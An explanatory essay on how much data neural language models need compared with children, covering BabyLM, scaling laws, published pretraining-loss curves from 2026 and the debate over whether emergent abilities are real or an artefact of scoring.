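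So GPT-3 was trained on about 2,100 times as many words as a 12-year-old has heard. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes that a child hears 30,000 words a day. At that rate, a child would need about 19,000 years to hear as many words as GPT-3 was trained on. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives a figure of 350 million words for someone of college age, and GPT-3's total is still 600 times that.

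Newer models have widened the gap between networks and people. Frank (2026) notes in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* that even open-source models now routinely train on trillions of words. A model trained on 10 trillion words would have seen 100,000 times as many as the 12-year-old.

One objection to the comparison is that children learn from more than words. They see and touch the things people talk about, and they get answers when they speak. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) therefore treats the comparison as a rough illustration. Counting everything a child sees and hears would shrink the gap in total data, but the size of the change depends on how much of it helps with language. Sight cannot account for the whole difference, since children born blind also learn to talk.

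Evolution also complicates the comparison. A baby is born with a brain that evolution has shaped over millions of years, while a network starts with random weights, so pretraining may have to supply some of what evolution provides as well as what a child learns. This might explain why networks need more data, but it doesn't reduce the amount they need. The explanation also partly supports critics such as Marcus and Lake, who wanted researchers to build more knowledge into networks from the start.

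A third objection is that language models learn far more than children do. GPT-3's training text covered science, law and history in several languages, and no 12-year-old knows all of that. A fairer comparison would measure how much text a model needs to learn what a child knows.

Frank compared how children's and language models' vocabularies grew as they received more language. Children learned words faster as they heard more speech, but language models did not speed up with more data, even when they trained on speech directed at children. Breadth of knowledge cannot explain this result, because Frank compared only word learning. He suggests that children's growing efficiency may be one reason they need so much less data than models.

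### Training on a child's budget

Researchers can also limit a model to the number of words a child hears, as the BabyLM challenge has invited them to do since 2023. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the challenge's main track, limited to 100 million words, and a smaller one limited to 10 million. About 40% of the first round's text was intended or suitable for children, including speech to children, children's books and simplified English. The rest came from sources such as Wikipedia.

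On the challenge's own tests, the winners of the first round outscored some models that had trained on trillions of words. Many of these tests measure grammar. One of them, BLiMP, pairs a correct sentence with a slightly altered, incorrect one and checks which the model assigns a higher probability. A high score therefore shows that a network can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but not that it can hold a conversation or has a child's knowledge of the world.

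The BabyLM rules limit the amount of text but not the computing power, except for a cap of ten passes through the data, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). In 2025, the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was a model trained to fill in blanks, with the choice of hidden words changing during training. Other strong entries combined filling in blanks with predicting the next word. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth round, which added a track in English, Dutch and Chinese. A separate Chinese contest, described in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), took place the same year.

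Another approach is to train on what particular children heard. *Baby Scale* (2026) used transcripts of videos recorded in the homes of children aged 6 to 36 months. As the amount of text grew, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on word meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text. One would expect this if children learn grammar largely from speech, and learn what a cup is largely from handling cups. Results also varied considerably from one child's transcripts to another's.

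*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports that even the pooled transcripts used to train these models came to only 4.67 million words, while a young child may hear tens of millions. The models' low scores are therefore weak evidence about what a network could learn from everything a child hears.

### Getting more out of limited text

Companies also have a practical reason to care about this problem, because their computing power is growing much faster than the supply of web text. The simplest response is to train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises 2023 experiments in which up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, but the benefit of further passes shrank quickly.

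*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examined what a developer could achieve with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens, about 140 million words, which is not far above BabyLM's limit. The researchers made repeated passes over the data, trained larger models and used stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising its examples. They then averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated the loss this combination would approach as the models grew in size and number, and found that their standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match it. A single model one-eighth the size could keep 83% of the benefit of averaging, so the final model need not take much computing power to run.

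In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), a model first trained briefly on abstract, artificially generated data needed 66% as much web text to match a model trained without this warm-up. For computer code, it needed 75% as much.

These savings are real but small beside a 2,100-fold gap. Most recent progress in pretraining may also have come from better text rather than networks that learn more from the same text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the computing power needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han caution that selecting text carefully may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb lower-quality text.

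They also point out that companies deliberately use more text than would be most economical for training alone, up to 100 times as much for leading models. A smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards, when many people are using it. Some of the gap between models and children is therefore due to a business decision, and companies use more tokens than the minimum a network needs.

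### Which half of the charge still stands

Language models no longer need thousands of labelled examples for each new task, at least when the task resembles something in their pretraining text. People now routinely give them a new task with an instruction and no examples. This fits what both sides said about Frostbite. The reviewer had blamed DQN's slow learning on its lack of prior experience, and Lake and his colleagues had called such experience the secret of human learning. Pretraining gave language models a version of it.

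Marcus's charge that deep learning is data-hungry still holds for the total amount of data, and training sets have grown since he made it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that today's methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on "a very large corpus of data". The grammar results from BabyLM show that networks can learn some things from the number of words a child encounters, but no model has acquired the general abilities of a commercial language model from that little data.

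How much this inefficiency matters in practice depends on how much text exists. English has so much that companies can make up for slow learning by buying more computing power. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) describes an attempt to train a BabyLM model in isiXhosa, a South African language that children learn from the people around them. The attempt showed the limits of the approach for languages that lack suitable public collections of text.

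## Learning curves: how error falls with data, model size and computing power

Training a network on more text with more computing power makes up for slow learning only if the network keeps improving. Researchers check this with learning curves, which plot a network's error against the amount of data it trained on. The first broad set of these curves dates from 2017, the year before Marcus published his ten concerns.

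### Power laws in 2017

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured learning curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Their experiments used about 50 years of processing time on graphics chips. For each task, they trained networks on increasing fractions of the data, for example 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on. They adjusted the network's size to suit each fraction and measured its error on examples not used in training.

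In all four areas, the error followed a power law:

error = a × (number of training examples)^−b

The constant b, called the exponent, sets how steeply the error falls. Under a power law, multiplying the data by a given factor divides the error by the same amount, however much data there already is. Earlier theoretical work had mostly predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, but Hestness and colleagues found exponents between 0.07 and 0.35.

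With an exponent of 0.5, four times as much data halves the error. For German-to-English translation the exponent was about 0.128, so halving the error would take about 225 times as much data. With an exponent of 0.07 it would take about 20,000 times as much.

Both sides could have cited these results. The networks improved predictably, with no sudden limit, but they were as data-hungry as the critics said. Marcus had conceded that infinite data might leave little need for other techniques, and the curves showed how much more data each further drop in error required.

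Better designs and training methods lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues also expected every curve to flatten eventually, once the only mistakes left were those no model could avoid (irreducible error). The curves provide little evidence about brittleness, because the test examples were of the same kind as the training examples.

### The laws for language models

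Three years later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for transformers. Their models ranged from 768 weights to 1.5 billion, and they trained them on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They fitted three scaling laws, each for the case where only one resource is in short supply:

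L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. N is the number of weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. D is the number of training tokens. C is the computing power used in training, measured in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ calculations each), assuming the developer chooses the best model size for it.

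The second formula gives a loss of 2.09 with 23 billion tokens, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 12% for the correct token. With 230 billion tokens, the loss is 1.68 and the typical probability is about 19%. Any tenfold increase in data lowers the loss by about 20%, because 10^−0.095 is 0.80. Halving the loss takes roughly 1,500 times as much data (2^(1/0.095)).

| Resource | Fall in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
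|---|---|---|
| Weights | 16% | about 9,100 times |
| Data | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Computing power | 11% | about 1 million times |

The constants depend on how the text is split into tokens, so they have no deeper meaning. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss, as long as the number of weights stayed the same.

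"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training data. Larger models had lower loss on both familiar and unfamiliar text, but the loss on unfamiliar text stayed higher by a roughly constant amount. The rebuilt ImageNet test had shown much the same pattern.

### Why larger models need fewer examples

Kaplan and colleagues found that a larger model reaches a given loss with fewer training examples than a smaller one. One formula covers the case where both weights and data are limited:

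L = [(8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.8 + 5.4 × 10¹³ / D]^0.095

The expression in brackets adds two shortfalls, one from too few weights and one from too little data. A target loss fixes their total, so a model with more weights can reach the target with less data. For a target of 2.5, using the constants from the separate laws, which only approximate the combined fit, a model with 1 billion weights needs about 8.4 billion tokens, and a model with 10 billion weights needs about 3.9 billion. A model with 100 million weights cannot reach the target with any amount of text. This explanation relies on the fitted curve and does not show what the larger network does differently inside.

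Going from 10 billion weights to 100 billion reduces the data needed by only another 8%, because nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the limited amount of data. The same formula suggests that a network trained on only the 100 million words a 12-year-old might have heard could not get its loss below about 3.4, however large it was. With GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, the limit would be about 1.6. Better training methods can lower both numbers, but size alone would not let these networks learn from as few words as a child hears.

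### A better balance, and a floor

A developer with more computing power has to divide it between a larger model and more text, since training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token of text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of it to enlarge the model. By their formulas, a developer with 100 times the computing power should use about 29 times as many weights and only 3.5 times as much data. GPT-3 fitted that advice, with fewer than two training tokens for each weight.

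Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the earlier balance between model size and data in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They concluded that the number of weights and the amount of data should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with 100 times the computing power should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which was four times as large and had been trained with about the same computing power on far less text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the corrected balance cut the computing power needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the leading models of the time.

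Hoffmann and colleagues used a formula with an extra term:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The last two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, but E, the irreducible loss, remains because text is partly unpredictable. If a document recorded the rolls of a fair die, no model could get its average loss on those numbers below 1.79, the natural logarithm of 6. The 2020 laws had no such term, so the loss they predicted would eventually fall to zero, although Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the curves had to flatten before then.

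A small improvement can matter more than it appears to, because no model can reduce the loss below the floor, E. If E is 1.7, a fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.9 is only 5% of the total, but a third of the loss that any model could remove.

### Two ways to read one curve

On a chart where each step along both axes multiplies the value by ten, a power law is a straight line. A company can train some small models and extend the line to estimate how much better a much larger model will be before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the line bending at the largest scales they tested.

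On ordinary axes the curve drops quickly and then levels off. If a model starts with a loss of 4, successive tenfold increases in data bring it down to 3.2, 2.6, 2.1 and 1.7. The fourth increase lowers the loss about half as much as the first but takes a thousand times as much additional data.

Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them depends on facts the curve doesn't show, including how quickly the resources become cheaper. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a millionfold saving (20 halvings) would take about 13 years, even for a company whose budget and chips never changed. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of maths, science and games of skill had fallen faster still,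 about 13-fold a year since 2023.

Another question is how much a small fall in loss is worth. If the last few percent of improvement enable a model to prove theorems, they may be worth more than all the earlier improvement. The argument for scaling therefore depends on a link between loss and ability.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and the scaling hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a broader argument in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He observed that researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, with good results at first. As computing power became cheaper, general methods that could use more of it overtook these programs. He singled out two such methods, search and learning, and drew his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson was bitter because much of the researchers' ingenuity had not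 mattered in the long run.

Sutton's advice is close to the opposite of what Marcus and Lake recommended. But he generalised from past successes, and in several of them training data was easy to produce. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself, but nobody can rerun a medical trial millions of times. Image recognition also kept one piece of built-in knowledge, convolution, for many years. Sutton argued for methods that improve with more computing power, not for any particular network, so a new learning algorithm could replace the transformer without contradicting him.

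Proponents of the scaling hypothesis argue that a large enough network will acquire broad intelligence just by getting better at prediction. They reason that loss falls predictably as networks and their training data grow, and that predicting text very well requires much of the knowledge and reasoning that went into writing it.

The learning curves support the first premise. The second is plausible for some text. A model that has never seen "17 × 24 =" can reliably predict "408" only if it can multiply. But the loss is an average over all tokens, and most have nothing to do with multiplication. If one token in a million is the answer to such a problem, learning to multiply might raise the probability the model assigns to that answer from 1% to nearly 100%, yet the average loss would fall by less than 0.000005. The model could lower its loss far more by learning how news headlines are usually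 worded.

A scaling law therefore predicts a model's average loss but not which abilities produce it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Researchers also dispute whether some abilities appear suddenly as models grow.

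### Testing the link between loss and ability

Leading companies rarely published their models' losses until late 2026. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released figures for 13 models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's chart shows log-perplexity, which is the same average negative logarithm described earlier. Pachocki proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards.

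Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 study and was now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's curve twelve days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss leaves out everything the model gains from reinforcement learning.

*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report by 机器之心 on Kaplan's article, gives figures that show how much this matters. The ability score comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

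| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own scale, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

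The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 fits the hypothesis better. OpenAI trained neither to reason at length before answering, and the model with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. Loss seems to predict ability reasonably well among models with similar later training, but poorly otherwise.

Outsiders can use models with openly available weights to estimate how much recent progress came without better text prediction. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose pretrained versions predicted text equally well. Their ability scores still rose over time, at 52% of the pace of the best open models, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov cautions that the leading companies' private models may differ. If they don't, roughly half of the recent gains would have happened without any improvement in prediction.

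More computing power brought greater ability in both ways, but the 2020 laws describe only one of them. All of these gains count as evidence for the scaling hypothesis only if it includes reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

### The slowdown of 2024 and 2025

By the end of 2024, many people thought that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) wrote that growing evidence suggested pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use instead.

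OpenAI's figures put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The blog Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

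Overall progress in AI did not slow down when gains from pretraining paused, so people who expected the pause to stop AI from improving were wrong. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 onward as in the two years before.

GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4o and had a clearly lower loss, so the pause does not mean that increasing model size had stopped helping. Raschka says pretraining never plateaued and had only become boring compared with reinforcement learning, which got most of the attention. The flat stretch in OpenAI's record fits that account, since a company that gets more from reinforcement learning has less reason to pay for larger pretraining runs.

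The limited supply of text was a second reason to expect progress to stall. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. They predicted that language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Under the 2020 law for data, halving GPT-3's loss would take about 440 trillion tokens, more than that entire stock.

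Developers can stretch the supply of text by repeating it, finding methods that learn more from it, and generating artificial text with the models themselves. The supply is still limited, and the limit matters most for the simplest plan of keeping the same method and adding more web pages. But a shortage of text did not stop the loss from falling in 2026.

### The fall in loss in 2026

Two days after OpenAI's figures appeared, the evaluation group METR analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). METR fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased model. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR's range for the speed-up was about 4 to 10 times.

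GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, had a loss of 0.761, and the unreleased model had reached 0.732. GPT-4o typically assigned the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and the unreleased model assigned it about 48%. Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Under a power law, if computing power grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by the same percentage every year, so each year's fall is slightly smaller than the last. For the yearly fall to become seven times as large, resources must have grown much faster than before or the methods must have improved.

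The measurement may also be misleading. The test text came only from OpenAI's own code, and a company can improve its score on code by training on more of it without making its model better at everything else. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. The blog expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI admitted the amount of test text was small.

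Anthropic's curve makes it less likely that the acceleration is an artefact, because a different company measured it with different models. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. From April to November 2026 it fell from 0.250 to 0.225, counting an unreleased model at the end. That is about 0.043 a year, roughly two and a half times as fast. The acceleration was therefore not unique to OpenAI, though a sevenfold acceleration may be.

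机器之心 reports METR's observation that scores on the capabilities index did not accelerate by a similar amount in 2026. The same fall in loss can evidently produce different gains in ability at different times.

### Better algorithms or sheer size

A better method lowers a network's whole learning curve, instead of moving the network along it as more data does. Because the curves are so flat, matching even a small drop in loss takes much more data. With a data exponent of 0.095, a method that reduces the loss by 10% at every scale achieves about the same reduction as training on three times as much data.

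Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power, using more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same collections of Wikipedia articles and other text. They fitted a scaling law in which each weight and each token became more effective every year. From this fit, they estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months, with a plausible range of about 5 to 14 months. Even so, growth in computing power contributed more to the improvement over those years than better methods did.

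By 2026 the main source of progress seems to have shifted from computing power to algorithms, at least at Anthropic. 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far fewer. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ by the formula above, so those models used at most about 300 times as many. Kaplan wrote that improved algorithms had become the main source of growth in ability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ calculations in one training run.

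OpenAI's curve plots loss against time, so it cannot settle the matter in OpenAI's case. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis. Under the 2020 law, a fall in loss from 0.9 to 0.744 in a year, METR's recent rate, would take about 45 times as much computing power if nothing else improved. This estimate is rough because the exponent came from web pages and may be different for code.

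Patel and Han compared small models and found that better training text had saved about three times as much computing power as better network designs. If the same holds for large models, part of what companies call algorithmic progress comes from choosing or writing better training text.

Size and method are also not fully separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and become valuable only in large ones. In his invented example, a design saves 10% at a small scale but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Researchers without large computers might discard such a method as useless. Companies also find improvements by running huge numbers of experiments, and Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important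 resource in AI research, for those experiments, artificial text and reinforcement learning.

This only partly supports the scaling hypothesis. The companies with the most computing power made the fastest progress, as Sutton would have expected. But if Kaplan is right, the gains of 2026 came mostly from changes in how the networks learn, and a developer who had only scaled up the methods of 2020 would have fallen far behind.

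## Abilities that appear only in larger models

With the scaling laws of 2020, a developer could estimate a larger model's loss before training it, but not whether the model would be able to add. OpenAI's researchers learned that only by testing eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million weights to 175 billion. Each arithmetic test had 2,000 randomly generated questions, and only an exact answer counted. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives these scores for prompts with 50 worked examples:

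| Weights | Two-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% | 2.9% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% | 4.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% | 7.1% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 29.2% |

Under the 2020 formula for model size, going from 6.7 billion to 13 billion weights should lower the loss by about 5%. The same increase raised the score on two-digit addition from 12% to 56%. Three-digit addition improved at larger sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8%, and the largest got 80%.

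GPT-3 had probably not memorised the answers to the arithmetic problems. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports that a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions used to test the model. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating the sums.

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, wrote that a model's average loss is easier to predict than its individual abilities, just as seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a single day. Addition problems make up so little of the text used to measure average loss that a model can go from failing at addition to succeeding without a visible kink in its loss curve. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, worried that harmful abilities could appear in the same way.

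Even the loss on a single answer can fall smoothly as models grow, while their behaviour changes in stages. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) describes a test in which models of GPT-3's type had to name the first and second presidents of the United States. Tiny models gave the right names almost no probability, larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest told the two questions apart.

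### Wei's definition and cases

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. The idea goes back to *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) drew most of its cases from earlier papers. For each task, it plotted the scores of a family of models against the number of calculations used to train them. A task qualified as emergent if the scores stayed close to random guessing up to some scale and then rose well above it.

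| Task | Close to chance | Clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 versions below 13 billion weights | GPT-3 with 13 billion |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | models of about 10 billion weights or fewer | Chinchilla (70 billion) and Gopher (280 billion) |
| Word in Context, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | GPT-3 (175 billion) and Chinchilla | Google's PaLM (540 billion) |

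Some prompting methods also helped only larger models. Asking a model to write out its steps beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with at least about 10²³ calculations, roughly a third of GPT-3's total.

Wei and colleagues thought these sizes could change. A version of PaLM with 62 billion weights did better than chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, an earlier Google model with 137 billion weights, had not. Better training text and a different way of splitting up numbers may explain this. Training models to follow instructions at first helped only those with at least 68 billion weights, but another group soon got a similar result with 11 billion.

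"Emergent" has other meanings, which makes arguments about it hard to follow. Rogers and Luccioni found at least four in research on language models, including properties for which the model had no training data and properties that the developers did not know they were training. GPT-3's addition fits Wei's definition, but it may not fit the first of these, since the web contains plenty of arithmetic. A sudden rise in a test score does not show that a model has learned something absent from its training data. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a critique from complexity science, distinguishes properties that arise from many simple parts from those that depend on complex inputs. The abilities of a model trained on much of the web seem closer to the second kind.

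### Does the scoring create the jump?

Stanford researchers raised the main objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). They argued that the models had improved gradually and that all-or-nothing scoring made the improvement look sudden. The paper won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

Their explanation uses the same arithmetic as the Tower of Hanoi table, with tokens in place of moves. For an answer of ten tokens, it gives:

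| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Average number of right tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 90% |

From the second row to the third, the average number of correct tokens rises by less than one, but the share of perfect answers rises by 55 percentage points. Small tests exaggerate the effect, because a model in the first row would score zero on a 200-question test about four times out of five and so would seem to have no ability.

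The calculation assumes that each token is right or wrong independently. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, since one forgotten carry can make several digits wrong, but the calculated curves look much like the published ones.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first tested its explanation, that sudden jumps in ability result from how answers are scored, on four versions of GPT-3. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only exact matches counted as correct, accuracy on longer answers jumped in the larger models. The paper then rescored the same answers by counting how many tokens would have to be added, deleted or replaced to correct each one. On this measure, the models improved steadily with size. With more test questions, even the smallest version gave more exact answers than chance would produce.

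They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which Wei and colleagues had taken many of their cases. Of its 39 preferred scoring methods, at most five showed any sign of emergence. More than 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent by hand appeared under just two methods. One was exact match, and the other gives a full point if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability and nothing otherwise. BIG-Bench also has about 88,000 combinations of task, scoring method and model family, by the paper's rough counts, so a few would look like sudden jumps by chance.

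"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports an experiment designed to produce an apparent jump in ability. The researchers trained transformers of increasing size to classify the handwritten characters in Omniglot, and accuracy on single characters rose gradually. When they gave credit only for getting several characters in a row right, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

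This is strong evidence that scoring can create a jump, and that it did so in the arithmetic tests that had made emergence famous. It does not show that every jump has this cause, and Schaeffer and his co-authors wrote that they were not ruling out emergent abilities in language models.

### Two replies

One reply is that people need whole answers. One wrong digit makes a sum wrong, and one wrong line may stop a program from running. The model in the last row of the table can do a job that the model in the first row cannot, even if the improvement between them was smooth. Scoring by tokens may help researchers predict the change in usefulness, but it does not make that change less abrupt.

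The other reply is that some jumps remain under smoother scoring. Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022 and called it incomplete, partly because they also saw jumps on tasks where the model only had to choose among options. They did find that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer was improving in models whose scores were still close to chance, which supports Schaeffer's account. But the improvement in loss did not indicate the model size at which scores would start to rise.

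Smooth scores can also mislead. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to remove the jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice results. This score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the right ones (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that picks one at random with complete confidence averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second score is half the first, even though neither model is better than chance at identifying the correct option.

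Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made this point about the Brier score in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They also tried another smooth measure, the probability a model gives to the correct option. On MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, this probability stayed at the level of guessing and then began to rise, just as accuracy did. This is better evidence of a real change, because the probability has no built-in threshold.

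### Thresholds in loss instead of size

Du and colleagues, at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, also questioned whether size was the right thing to measure. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models' pretraining loss with their scores on 12 tests.

Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (the two exams, the GSM8K maths problems and a Chinese translation of those problems), the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion weights all began to improve at that point.

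A small model can therefore gain an "emergent" ability if it trains for long enough. Du and colleagues redefined an emergent ability as one that models with a higher loss lack and models with a lower loss have. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a similar pattern in much smaller networks that had to recall sequences from earlier in their input. Larger networks learned to do this from fewer examples, but nearly all the networks learned it at about the same loss.

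The figure of 2.2 applies only to Du's experiment, because loss depends on the text and on how a developer splits it into tokens. It also doesn't explain why the models began to solve maths problems at that loss rather than at 2.5 or 1.9. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tests are harder than the others. The new definition also leaves out whatever a model learns after pretraining. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* extends the term to reasoning models, which rely heavily on later reinforcement learning.

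### The luck of a single training run

Training a large model is so expensive that companies usually train only one of each size. Every run starts from random weights and uses the training examples in a random order, so a second model of the same size might turn out differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers hundreds of times to see how much this randomness affects the results.

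In one experiment, researchers trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. For each size, they trained 200 networks that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training examples. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the networks grew.

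Suppose the chance of success is 10% at the smallest of five sizes, then 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A company that trains one network of each size might well see three failures followed by two successes and conclude that the fourth size is the minimum, even though one in ten of the smallest networks would succeed. Zhao's experiment did have a true minimum, since single-layer networks never managed the longer numbers, but it was far below the size at which most runs succeeded.

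The two groups also appeared when the researchers measured loss, so the scoring did not create them. Zhao and colleagues therefore disagree with both sides. They think many jumps are real, because a network either learns the skill or does not, but that luck partly determines the size at which one published model shows a jump.

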